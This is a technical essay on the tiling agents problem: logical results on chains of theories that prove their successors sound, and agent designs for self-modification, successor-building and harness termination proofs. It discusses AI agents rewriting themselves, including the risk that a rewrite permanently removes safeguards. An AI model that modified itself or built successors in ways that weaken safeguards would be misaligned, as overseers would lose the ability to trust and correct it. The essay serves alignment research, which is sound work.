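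Real agents also learn from the world. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that ε₀ is an ordinal because a trusted mathematics professor said so. Such learning could raise a successor above its parent's level. Alexander replies that a successor has made only finitely many observations at any given time, so we could give the parent the same observations before comparing the two. That works for one parent and one successor, but in a long chain, each agent could learn new mathematics before building its own successor, and its level could rise again. The theorem doesn't exclude an endless chain of this kind, so a builder could keep a chain going by continuing to supply well-justified axioms from outside.

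### Copies and successors with several builders

An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same level as the original. According to Alexander, this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, and William Reinhardt had shown that no truthful machine of this idealised kind can know both. Once a machine knows that its code is program number e, "I know A" becomes "program e lists A", which is a statement of arithmetic, and Löb's theorem applies.

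A truthful machine can know that it is truthful without knowing its own code, or know its code without knowing that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson proved that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, as long as it doesn't know which. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which code it has but doesn't know that it is truthful. It gives the machine an axiom stating that its code has number n, and uses Kleene's recursion theorem to find an n that makes the axiom true. Neither machine could safely hand over to a copy of itself, because Carlson's can't tell that a given program is a copy, and Alexander's can tell but has no proof that the copy is truthful.

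The theorem also requires the parent to know all of the successor's code. Suppose X and X′ each write half of Y and keep their half secret. Alexander argues that if they trust each other, both can trust Y without knowing its full code, and Y may then have a higher level than either of them. In an endless chain of trusted agents, some successors must have more than one builder. Alexander calls this a Knight–Darwin law for artificial general intelligence, after the biological principle that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without an occasional cross.

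This exception is limited, because if a single agent X₀ created both X and X′, and could work out from them what Y's code would be and that Y would be truthful, then Y's level is lower than X₀'s. The arrangement also has safety drawbacks. X may know that X′ is honest, but that doesn't show that two halves written in secret will work properly together, and nobody would have read the complete program before it took over.

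### Endless chains of consistency proofs

Alexander's agents have to trust everything their successors know, but a parent whose goal is a safety claim only needs to prove that its successor's theory is consistent.

Gödel's second theorem rules out a circle of theories in which each proves the next consistent. If T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and T₂ proves T₀ consistent, then T₀ can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. But the theorem doesn't rule out an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent.

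Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list such a line, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that one can. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, state the result in two parts:

- There is a computable infinite sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent.
- For no such sequence can PA prove that *every* theory in it proves the next one consistent.

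Agents that used these theories could keep handing over to new successors forever. Each successor would still have a weaker theory than its parent, but every agent in the chain could use all of PA.

Each theory's proof about the next can be checked in PA, but no single proof in PA covers them all. Such a proof can exist in a stronger theory, which is how logicians know that the sequence works.

*Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a short proof of the second part for a theory weaker than PA, and the same argument works for PA. Let D be the statement that there is a computable sequence of theories containing PA such that the first is consistent, each proves the next consistent, and PA proves that each does. Assume D, and let T₀, T₁, … be such a sequence. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ also contains PA, so it can verify the rest of the sequence just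 as PA does. T₀ therefore proves D, using the sequence that starts at T₁. Since T₀ is consistent, PA together with D is consistent too.

PA can carry out this argument, so PA plus D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA plus D is then inconsistent, so PA refutes D.

### Trust in termination claims

If the parent also has to trust its successor's proofs that programs halt, it needs more than the successor's consistency. Logicians measure how much more with n-consistency. A theory is n-consistent if it stays consistent when we add any true Πₙ sentence. Equivalently, all its Πₙ₊₁ theorems are true.

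| What each theory proves about the next | Theorems of the next theory that must then be true | Is there an endless computable chain? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Π1, such as "no step is ever harmful" | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | Π2, such as "every run halts" | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | Π3, such as "for each part of the code, there is a step after which the program never rewrites that part" | No |

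Pakhomov and Walsh construct the chain for 1-consistency by counting down from a number that doesn't exist. Each theory in their sequence consists of some weak arithmetic and one extra axiom. The axiom of the nth theory has two parts:

- Some number p encodes a proof, using only Σ₂-induction, that a particular run halts, although that run never halts.
- If we start from weak arithmetic and add reflection for Π2 sentences p − n times, all the Π2 theorems of the resulting theory are true.

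The first part is false, because Σ₂-induction doesn't prove false termination claims, so there is no such p. But the theories can't refute the axiom. For each ordinary number m, they can check that m doesn't encode a proof of this kind, so they can prove that p is larger than 1, larger than 2, and so on. The countdown p − n therefore never reaches 0. The nth theory has at least one more round of reflection than the next, which lets it prove that the next theory is 1-consistent.

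A theory with a false axiom can still be right about termination. If a theory proves only true termination claims, it still does so after we add the false axiom "this theory proves a false termination claim". This is a version of Gödel's second theorem. Pakhomov and Walsh derive the axioms of their sequence from a theory of this kind.

An agent in this chain would trust its successor's termination proofs because of a false belief about Σ₂-induction. The belief wouldn't lead it to conclude that a program halts when it actually runs forever. But it would make the agent wrong about some claims of the form "there is a number such that, for all steps, …", so a builder would have to prevent the agent from acting on those claims.

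Walsh reports that every known endless descent of this kind uses self-reference or some other logical trick. A builder who wanted an endless chain would therefore have to give the agents artificial axioms, and would need a separate argument for trusting those axioms.

### Why trust in Π3 claims runs out

Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The proof resembles the one for D, but it doesn't assume that PA can verify the sequence.

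Suppose there is such a sequence, starting with T₀. The sentence "from T₁ on, each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" is Π2, since it means that for every n there is a certain proof. T₀ may be unable to prove this sentence, but because the sentence is true and T₀ is 2-consistent, we can add it to T₀ without causing a contradiction. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, the enlarged theory proves that there is a sequence of the same kind starting with T₁. So the assumption that such a sequence exists implies its own consistency, and Gödel's second theorem again shows that the assumption is false.

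The argument doesn't work for 1-consistency, because adding a true Π2 sentence to a 1-consistent theory may make the theory inconsistent. It covers all the higher levels, since a theory that is n-consistent for some n > 2 is also 2-consistent.

### Sequences that no program can list

The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov asked whether a chain for 2-consistency could exist if its members were harder to compute, for example if listing them required correct answers to halting problems. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on whether the formula for the sequence describes each theory's axioms ("sentence k is an axiom of theory n") or names a program that lists them ("program k lists the axioms of theory n").

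| What the formula describes | An endless chain exists for some description of the form | No endless chain exists for any description of the form |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Π1 | Σ1 |
| Programs, with each theory reasoning from the description | Π2 | Σ2 |

A device that solved the halting problem could decide every Π1 claim. We could use it to list the axioms of the theories in an endless chain of the first kind. The device wouldn't be enough for a chain of the second kind, because any sequence of program numbers computed with it has a Σ2 description.

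The difference comes from what each theory can prove about the next one's axioms. If the description of the axioms is Π1, "sentence k is an axiom of the next theory" may mean that some search never succeeds. The parent's theory may then be unable to prove which axioms its successor has. It proves only that whatever theory fits the description is 2-consistent. That wouldn't be enough for a parent to approve a specific program.

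A parent that has read its successor's code knows the program's number and can reason about that program without using a description of the whole sequence. For this case, Łełyk and Walsh prove that no chain for 2-consistency has a Σ2 description, provided each theory can prove that the sequence has a next member.

### What follows for chains of agents

These theorems are about theories, so applying them to agents is an inference. If every agent in a chain is a deterministic program that receives nothing from outside, we can list the whole chain by running the first agent until it writes its successor, then running the successor, and so on. The sequence of their theories is then computable too, as long as we can read each theory from the agent's code. The theorems would therefore have these consequences for parents that rely on the argument "my successor proved it, so it is true":

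- Trust in a successor's safety claims (Π1) can continue down the chain without end.
- So can trust in its termination claims (Π2).
- Trust in its Π3 claims can't, and neither can trust in everything it proves about arithmetic.

"Can" means only that logic doesn't force the chain to end. Nobody has shown that agents with such theories would be useful.

A chain that depends on outside input, such as sensor readings or coin tosses, may not be computable. The third consequence might then fail, but the agents would still need some way to find the right successor at each step.

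### Why Alexander's theorem doesn't contradict the endless chains

Alexander notes that endless chains of theories seem to contradict the theorem about agents, and answers that they exist only for weaker languages. These chains involve only trust in claims about numbers, such as Π1 and Π2 claims. The claim that a program is an ordinal program is about every infinite sequence of choices among the printed programs. Logicians call claims of this form Π¹₁. Another example is the claim that a robot halts whatever natural numbers its sensor shows, which the language of PA can't express.

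For trust in Π¹₁ claims, Pakhomov and Walsh reach the same conclusion as Alexander. Among theories that contain ACA₀, a slightly weaker version of ACA, and whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true, there is no infinite sequence, computable or not, in which each theory proves that the next has only true Π¹₁ theorems. *Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) repeats the proof in about half a page. The proof again removes the first theory, but this time the added sentence is "there is an infinite sequence of theories such that …". A theory with only true Π¹₁ theorems stays consistent when we add any true sentence of that form, so the proof works no matter how hard the sequence is to compute.

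Because these chains always end, Pakhomov and Walsh can rank theories by how long a chain each can start. A theory's rank is the smallest ordinal larger than the ranks of all the theories for which it can prove this kind of soundness. ACA₀ has rank 0, and adding reflection for Π¹₁ claims to it α times gives a theory of rank α. For strong enough theories, the rank equals the ordinal logicians already used to measure their strength.

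*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) considers families of true theories, some of which state the code and the truth of others. Whether such a family can contain an endless descent depends on the language. If the theories can refer to computable ordinals and contain basic facts about them, no endless descent is possible. Without these additions, some families do contain one, though the proof is indirect and doesn't produce an example. Each theory in such a descent would prove that the next is 2-consistent, so by Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about 2-consistency, no program could list the theories in it.

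Whether a gate needs Π¹₁ claims depends partly on its design. If proposers may choose any ordering for their ranking functions, the gate must judge proofs that an ordering has no infinite descending sequence, which is a Π¹₁ claim. A parent that has to trust its successor's judgement on all such proofs can't start an endless chain. If the gate instead allows only ranking functions that use Cantor normal forms, it needs to judge only safety and termination claims, and the limit on Π¹₁ trust no longer applies.

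## Agent designs that try to keep trust from running out

A chain of agents with no outside influence can continue forever only if no parent trusts everything its successor proves about arithmetic, or if some of the agents' beliefs are false. Several designs meet one of these conditions. For each design, a builder can ask whether the chain continues forever, whether the agents' beliefs are true, and what someone outside the chain has to assume.

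### Guarded descent

The most direct design gives agent number n a theory Tₙ that consists of PA and the axiom that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true (strictly, one axiom for each formula, as with uniform reflection). The axioms of T₀ mention T₁, whose axioms mention T₂, and no theory comes last, so the definition looks circular. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon 2013) reports a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

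Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. PA can prove from the definition that each theory proves the next one consistent, and the previous section showed that any sequence for which PA can prove this starts with an inconsistent theory.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report on tiling agents therefore adds a guard, which refers to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). The axiom of Tₙ becomes:

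"If no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true."

For any particular n, the agent can check all the numbers up to n. If ZF is consistent, it finds no contradiction and can trust its successor completely. But PA can't prove that the guard is satisfied for *every* n, because that would prove that ZF is consistent, so the argument against the first version no longer applies.

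The proof that the guarded theories are consistent starts by imagining the opposite of what we believe about ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction.
2. From Tₘ on, the guard fails and the extra axiom has no effect. These theories prove only what PA proves, which is true.
3. Tₘ₋₁ adds to PA only the claim that Tₘ's theorems are true. That claim is correct, so Tₘ₋₁'s theorems are true as well. The same reasoning works for Tₘ₋₂ and so on down to T₀.
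4. ZF can carry out this argument, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent".
5. If T₀ were actually inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and conclude that ZF is consistent. A consistent ZF can't prove that, by Gödel's second theorem.

So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and the same argument covers the other theories.

However, every one of these theories proves that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to all of them. Each enlarged theory then proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent, because it implies that Tₙ₊₁'s theorems are true and that ZF is consistent, so Tₙ₊₁ can't refute the consistency of ZF. PA can verify this for every n at once, because the new axiom guarantees that the guard is always satisfied. The enlarged theories must then be inconsistent, for the same reason as in the first version, which means that each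 Tₙ refutes "ZF is consistent".

This false belief is a termination claim. An agent in the chain would expect a search for a contradiction in ZF to halt, and might approve a plan to switch off a motor as soon as the search halts. Its safety claims are still reliable because its theory is consistent.

Even a better designed guard couldn't remove every false belief, because of the limit on 2-consistent chains that Łełyk and Walsh describe. The builder can keep the agents' beliefs true by requiring them to trust their successors less. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, presents a chain of theories that does this, which Fallenstein found with Paul Christiano. Agents using these theories can rely on their successors' claims about safety, but not on their successors' claims that something will eventually happen.

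### The procrastination paradox

In a thought experiment, there is an endless line of agents, one for each moment, and a button that any of them can press. The agents want only that one of them presses it at some point, so each agent presses the button unless there is a proof that a later agent will.

If the agents use the guarded theories, agent n can argue as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
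2. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. So some agent after agent n will press the button.

Agent n therefore doesn't press the button. Every other agent can find the same short proof about its own successor, so no agent ever presses it.

The agents' false belief about ZF explains where they expect the press to come from. If ZF had a contradiction, the agents from that point on would have only PA and no special reason to trust their successors. Because PA's theorems are true, these agents couldn't all prove that a later agent will press, so one of them would press. Since the belief about ZF is false, the earlier agents are relying on an agent that doesn't exist.

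Nothing harmful happens in this story. A claim such as "no agent ever presses the wrong button" is true, and the agents could prove it and pass it on to their successors. The failure is a lack of progress, which no check for harmful steps will detect.

Every real line of agents is finite, which is a reason to doubt that the paradox matters in practice. If there is a last agent and everyone knows it, that agent has no successor to rely on and has to press the button, though possibly much later than anyone wanted. The paradox also shows a flaw in proofs of progress that rely only on another agent's proof, because every step can be valid even though no agent ever acts.

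One remedy is to use a ranking function, which assigns an ordinal to a task, and to let an agent leave the task to its successor only if that ordinal decreases. The agents can then postpone the task only finitely many times, though proving this requires a theory strong enough for the ordinals in use. Alternatively, the builder can make the task lose value with delay. If the value of pressing the button falls by 1 per cent at each step, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses however much it trusts its successors.

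### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also devised a chain in which all agents use the same theory. Its language contains a constant κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for a natural number that the axioms don't specify. With □ for "this theory proves", the theory consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1))

If κ is greater than 0, anything the theory proves about κ also holds for κ − 1. An agent that uses this theory takes an action only after proving that the action will cause no harm for κ steps.

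To approve a successor of the same design, the parent reasons by cases. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. If κ is larger than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, and by the axiom the action is then safe for κ − 1 steps. The handover takes one more step, which the parent can check directly, giving the κ safe steps it had to prove. The successor can approve its own successor the same way, so the chain never has to end.

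Löb's theorem doesn't cause trouble here. If φ is "0 = 1", the axiom implies only that if the theory is inconsistent, then κ is 0, which does not prove the theory consistent.

An observer outside the chain can show by induction that the theory's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they claim nothing. The theorems follow from true axioms, so they are true as well.
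- Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms say that every theorem holds for n, which is what we just supposed. So the axioms are true, and therefore the theorems are too.

If an agent proves that an action is safe for κ steps, then the action is safe for 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, and so is safe forever. The agent can't draw this conclusion itself, because an axiom that let it pass from κ to all numbers would let the theory prove its own consistency, which would make the theory inconsistent. An observer can draw it, but only in a stronger theory, such as set theory, because the induction is about the truth of all arithmetical sentences.

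These agents don't procrastinate. Suppose the successor has a proof that somebody will press the button later. That claim doesn't mention κ, so the parent can conclude only that either κ is 0 or somebody will press the button. The parent can't rule out that κ is 0, because everything it can prove also holds when κ is 0, so it presses the button itself. But this also means the parent can never leave an unfinished task to its successor merely because the successor has a proof that the task will get done. To delegate the task, the parent would have to predict what the successor will actually do, contrary to the Vingean principle.

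### Comparing how soon two programs can fail

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, replaces goals and actions with a small game. A program X gets one of two questions. The first is whether it would like some chocolate, and the right answer is yes. The second shows X the code of another program Y and asks whether X accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts from X. X can also ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence.

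Some winning programs are easy to write. A program X can refuse all successors or accept only exact copies of itself. It can also accept the programs that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves to be winners, but then it rejects itself, because its own victory depends on PA being right.

An alternative program X, which accepts Y if PA proves the sentence S, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", accepts every Y. Suppose PA proves S. Then X accepts Y. If Y is a winner, S is true. If Y is a loser, accepting it makes X a loser too, so S is still true because its first half is false. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, whatever Y is.

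The post's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either.

X can't lose in one step. If PA's proofs are right, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two. Its successors then can't lose in two steps either, so X can't lose in three, and so on for every n. X also accepts itself, since no program can lose sooner than itself, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

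The steps count generations of successors, not running time. A Y that runs X to the end and then refuses the chocolate therefore loses in one step, and X rejects it, although one reader objected that this Y would take longer than X. Wei Dai suggested a variant in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. cousin_it showed that the two rules are not equivalent by finding a program that passes the step comparison but fails Dai's test.

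The argument requires PA's theorems about these comparisons to be true, which is a stronger assumption than PA's consistency. X never has to prove this. The builder has to assume it, but probably believes it anyway. However, X can't move to a stronger theory, such as by accepting a successor that makes the same comparison with ZF in place of PA. PA can't rule out that ZF is inconsistent while PA's theorems are all true. In that case, the successor could accept a program that refuses chocolate, and lose in two steps, while X couldn't. X therefore rejects the successor, even though most mathematicians would consider it an improvement.

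Payor keeps the game but changes what the program has to prove. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. The bot accepts a successor when it finds a proof that the successor is good. Proving that the bot itself is good is then trivial, because it takes the chocolate and, by design, accepts only programs with such proofs, so it accepts itself. An outside observer can conclude that, if the proofs are right, every program in the chain is good and takes the chocolate.

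Payor's definition of "good" refers to itself, so a reader worried that several definitions might satisfy it, and that agents using different ones would reject one another. The reader then noticed that Löb's theorem makes them all provably equivalent. The design is still fragile, as Payor admits. For example, the bot rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof exists. To accept such a successor, the bot would have to assume that its own theory is right.

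### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver lets an agent act on that kind of indirect evidence. The design adds a new predicate to arithmetic, "assertible", which means that there is a perfect justification for a sentence. (The justification may be any sound argument, not necessarily a proof in one fixed theory.) Two of its rules matter most here:

- Capture: if A, then A is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for each n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

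Weaver gives up release (if A is assertible, then A), which is the converse of capture. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain the new predicate, so the agent can't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

The reason is a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. With release, any assertible sentence would be true, so L, being false, could not be assertible. But then L would also be true. Excluded middle would allow a similar argument that ends with "0 = 1 is assertible".

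With one more axiom, that the main axioms are assertible, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then gives the agent a rule that whenever a statement A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. If an assistant reports that it has proved A in this system, the agent can conclude that A is assertible and act without seeing the proof. The agent can also act when it knows only "A, or the system proves A", since A is assertible in both cases.

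This is safe if Weaver's starting theory is sound, because the system then never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. If we start from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the agent may do anything.

Approving an independent successor is harder, since each handover adds another "it is assertible that" in front of the goal. Weaver therefore introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms that make each exactly 1 larger than the next. Agent i may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over. The successor's proof covers κ₂ layers of assertibility and the handover adds one, which gives the κ₁ layers the parent needs.

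These axioms don't make the theory inconsistent, because each proof uses only finitely many of them, and we can always find numbers that satisfy finitely many. But no natural numbers satisfy all of them, because κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on would have to decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large number, and doubts that the delegation problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pose it, can be solved without something artificial like this. Weaver also assumes without proof that the soundness result still holds when these constants are added.

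### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop a different rule, positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief. Under this rule, an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, and the usual derivation of Löb's theorem for knowledge depends on it. Both logics keep the rules that knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent. Instead of introspection, the first logic requires that an agent who believes A doesn't believe that it fails to know A. The second requires only that such an agent doesn't *know* that it fails to know A.

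This doesn't solve the problem for knowledge. Let L be the sentence "the agent doesn't know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know L, which proves L. But both logics have the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows L. Deriving this contradiction doesn't require positive introspection. Ahrenbach wants logics for agents who can form such sentences, but both logics are inconsistent when their language includes L.

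A gate that checks formal proofs couldn't drop introspection, because its theory can verify its own proofs. Weaver's choice is more useful for agents of this kind because it changes what permits an action without changing the facts about provability.

The designs that do produce chains compare as follows.

| Design | Does the chain continue forever? | Are the agents' beliefs true? | What must the builder accept? |
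|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's levels T+α | No | Yes | The theory at the starting level is sound |
| Guarded descent | Yes | No, because every agent believes that ZF is inconsistent | ZF is consistent, and only safety claims are reliable |
| Fallenstein's sound theories | Yes | Yes | Parents trust only safety claims |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes, whatever number κ is | PA is sound, and parents trust only claims about κ steps |
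| Step comparison | Yes | Yes | PA is right about the comparisons |
| Payor's bot | Yes | Yes | The bot's theory is sound |
| Weaver's delegation | Yes | Not as claims about natural numbers, because none fit the constants | The soundness result still holds with the constants added |

Of these designs, I expect parametric polymorphism or step comparison to help a builder most, but both guarantee only that nothing goes wrong.

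### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski has given up the proof-based approach, believing that expected value describes agents better than proof does, and that results about probabilities may be strong enough while relying on devices that look less suspicious. Demski also finds it more promising to prove safety properties of a whole system than to have the system prove a safety condition for each action. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In its framework, an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self.

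Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay gains $45 on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing. The agent would therefore like to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays on heads.

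Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately.

The framework treats a self-modifying action as one that forces the agent to respond in certain ways to other observations. To find out what a policy really does, we replace each such action with a harmless imitation, such as a robot only pretending to use a soldering iron on its circuits, and write the forced responses directly into the policy. We repeat this until no self-modification is left, and call the result the effective policy.

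Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always settles on exactly one effective policy, but in some decision problems it never ends. Suppose action a, the response to observation 1, installs b as the response to observation 2, while b installs a as the response to observation 1. Eliminating either action restores the other. The framework excludes such problems and therefore assumes that self-modification terminates. A builder would have to prove this by other means before applying the theorems.

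The theorem for UDT 1.1 has a one-line proof. If a policy's value depends only on its effective behaviour, a self-modifying policy has the same value as its effective policy, which doesn't self-modify. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it has planned every response in advance, so no part of it has to trust another part whose decisions it can't foresee.

UDT 1.0 is closer to a parent with an unpredictable successor. It makes each choice separately, and the choices can fail to fit together. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, even though green both times would earn more. Demski and colleagues rule out such traps by assuming that if a policy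 is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good by itself. They then prove that UDT 1.0 has no strict preference for self-modification, but they find the result unsatisfying because they have practically assumed that the agent trusts its own decisions.

Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion from more specific assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response doesn't modify anything.
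- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it when the agent would give the new response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from leaving the other response to its own search for the best pair of responses as from the best pair it could name.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the other response it would choose by itself also belongs to the best pair.
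- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

Fairness implies that a self-modifying action is worth as much as a certain pair of responses: an imitation now and the new response later. That pair is worth no more than the best pair. Because the agent has faith in its own search, it can expect at least the best pair's value if it leaves the later response to that search. The last two assumptions imply that it will give the search's response anyway. So some action that modifies nothing is at least as good as the self-modifying one.

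Although the point of the theorem is that the agent doesn't need to know which response it will give later, it does need to know how good that response will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also allows ties, so an agent may still rewrite itself when it expects no gain from doing so.

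### Replacing perfect foresight with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about foresight. It first allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. The rest of the proof doesn't magnify this error, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε.

The error shrinks if the agent learns. The paper describes an agent that repeatedly tests hypotheses, each of which specifies actions to take and a reward to expect. The agent's average preference for self-modification tends to zero under further assumptions about how closely its estimates match the rewards and how its choices depend on one another.

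An average can hide serious mistakes. If the agent strongly preferred a rewrite at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would do so 1,000 times in the first million steps, or 0.1 per cent of the time. The average would still tend to zero, although the mistakes would never stop. That may be acceptable for decisions the agent can reverse, but a single bad rewrite could permanently remove the safeguards.

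Another version of the result drops the assumptions about how the choices depend on one another, but requires the agent to try every relevant combination of responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent can learn the value of an irreversible rewrite without carrying it out, because under Fine-Grained Fairness imitating the rewrite is worth the same. But some ordinary actions are also irreversible, and the exploration requirement means the agent will eventually try them.

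Both versions keep Limited Self-Modification, so they don't cover a rewrite that leads to further rewrites. They also assume that the agent and its modified version share the same belief system. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor learns on its own and arrives at different estimates, as usually happens when one program builds another.

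## Verifying AI agents that run for a long time or rewrite themselves

Most AI agents today are much simpler than the designs in the previous section. They consist of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers often call a harness. The harness sends the model a request, the model picks an action such as reading a file or running a test, and the harness carries it out and puts the result in the next request. The model's choices are hard to predict, but the harness is conventional software, so builders can prove things about it.

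### An agent that splits tasks

Suppose a harness keeps a list of tasks, each with a number called its depth. At step k, the agent picks one task. If the task has depth 0, the agent does it and removes it from the list. If the task has a larger depth d, the agent replaces it with k tasks of depth d − 1. Tasks the agent picks later therefore break into more pieces, perhaps because it has found more details to deal with by then.

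The list can become very long, but the agent always finishes. We can show this by ranking the list: add up ω^d for every task of depth d, with the largest terms first. A list with one task of depth 2 and three of depth 0 has rank ω² + 3. Splitting a task of depth d replaces one ω^d with k copies of the smaller ω^(d−1), so the rank goes down however large k is. Removing a task of depth 0 also lowers the rank.

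Now let the agent work depth-first, finishing all the pieces of one task before it turns to the next. A single task of depth 3 then takes 14 steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What is left | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splits the task into 1 | 1 task of depth 2 | ω² |
| 2 | Splits it into 2 | 2 tasks of depth 1 | ω·2 |
| 3 | Splits one of them into 3 | 1 task of depth 1 and 3 of depth 0 | ω + 3 |
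| 4 to 6 | Does 3 tasks | 1 task of depth 1 | ω |
| 7 | Splits it into 7 | 7 tasks of depth 0 | 7 |
| 8 to 14 | Does 7 tasks | Nothing | 0 |

An agent that starts with a task of depth 2 finishes in 4 steps, but one that starts with a task of depth 4 takes 41·2^39 − 2 steps, or about 2.25·10^13. A task of depth 1 that starts at step k takes k + 1 steps, so the next task starts at step 2k + 1. A task of depth 2 that starts at step k turns into k tasks of depth 1, and the agent finishes them all just before step (k + 2)·2^k − 1. An agent that starts from depth 4 has two tasks of depth 2 at step 3. It finishes the first just before step 39 and the second just before step 41·2^39 − 1.

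At one step per second, that would take more than 700,000 years. If the agent started from depth 5, it would reach a step number with more than 10^30 digits before beginning the second of its two depth-3 tasks.

The order of work affects the running time but not whether the agent finishes. For example, the run in the table would take 11 steps instead of 14 if the agent split both tasks of depth 1 before doing anything else.

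Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) can prove that the agent finishes from any particular starting depth, but not from all depths at once, because the ranks ω, ω², ω³ and so on have no common bound below ω^ω. The running time confirms this limit. Each extra level of depth repeats the growth of the level below, as F₃ repeats F₂, so the running time eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function.

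PA proves the general claim by induction on d. Let P(d) mean "whenever a task of depth d comes up, the agent eventually finishes it". P(0) is true because the agent finishes a task of depth 0 in one step. If P(d) is true, the agent also finishes any task of depth d + 1, because it splits the task into finitely many tasks of depth d and finishes them one after another. P(d) has the form "for every step there is a later step", and PRA has no induction for claims of that form. A gate that used PRA would therefore reject an agent that PA can prove always finishes.

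### Copying whole plans

The task list is almost the same as a hydra whose branches are at most two segments high. A task of depth d corresponds to a node that is attached to the root and has d heads. If Hercules cuts off one of these heads at stage n, n + 1 nodes with d − 1 heads each take the node's place, whereas the agent would get n tasks of depth d − 1.

For PA to be unable to prove that the agent finishes, the agent has to copy tasks that contain other tasks. Suppose every task has a plan, the items of that plan have their own plans, and so on. Whenever the agent completes an innermost item at step k, it makes k copies of the surrounding item, including everything still nested inside it, so that it can try k more variations. These plans behave exactly like hydras. PA can prove that the agent finishes for any fixed limit on nesting depth, such as 10 levels, but it can't prove the general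 statement that the agent finishes at every depth.

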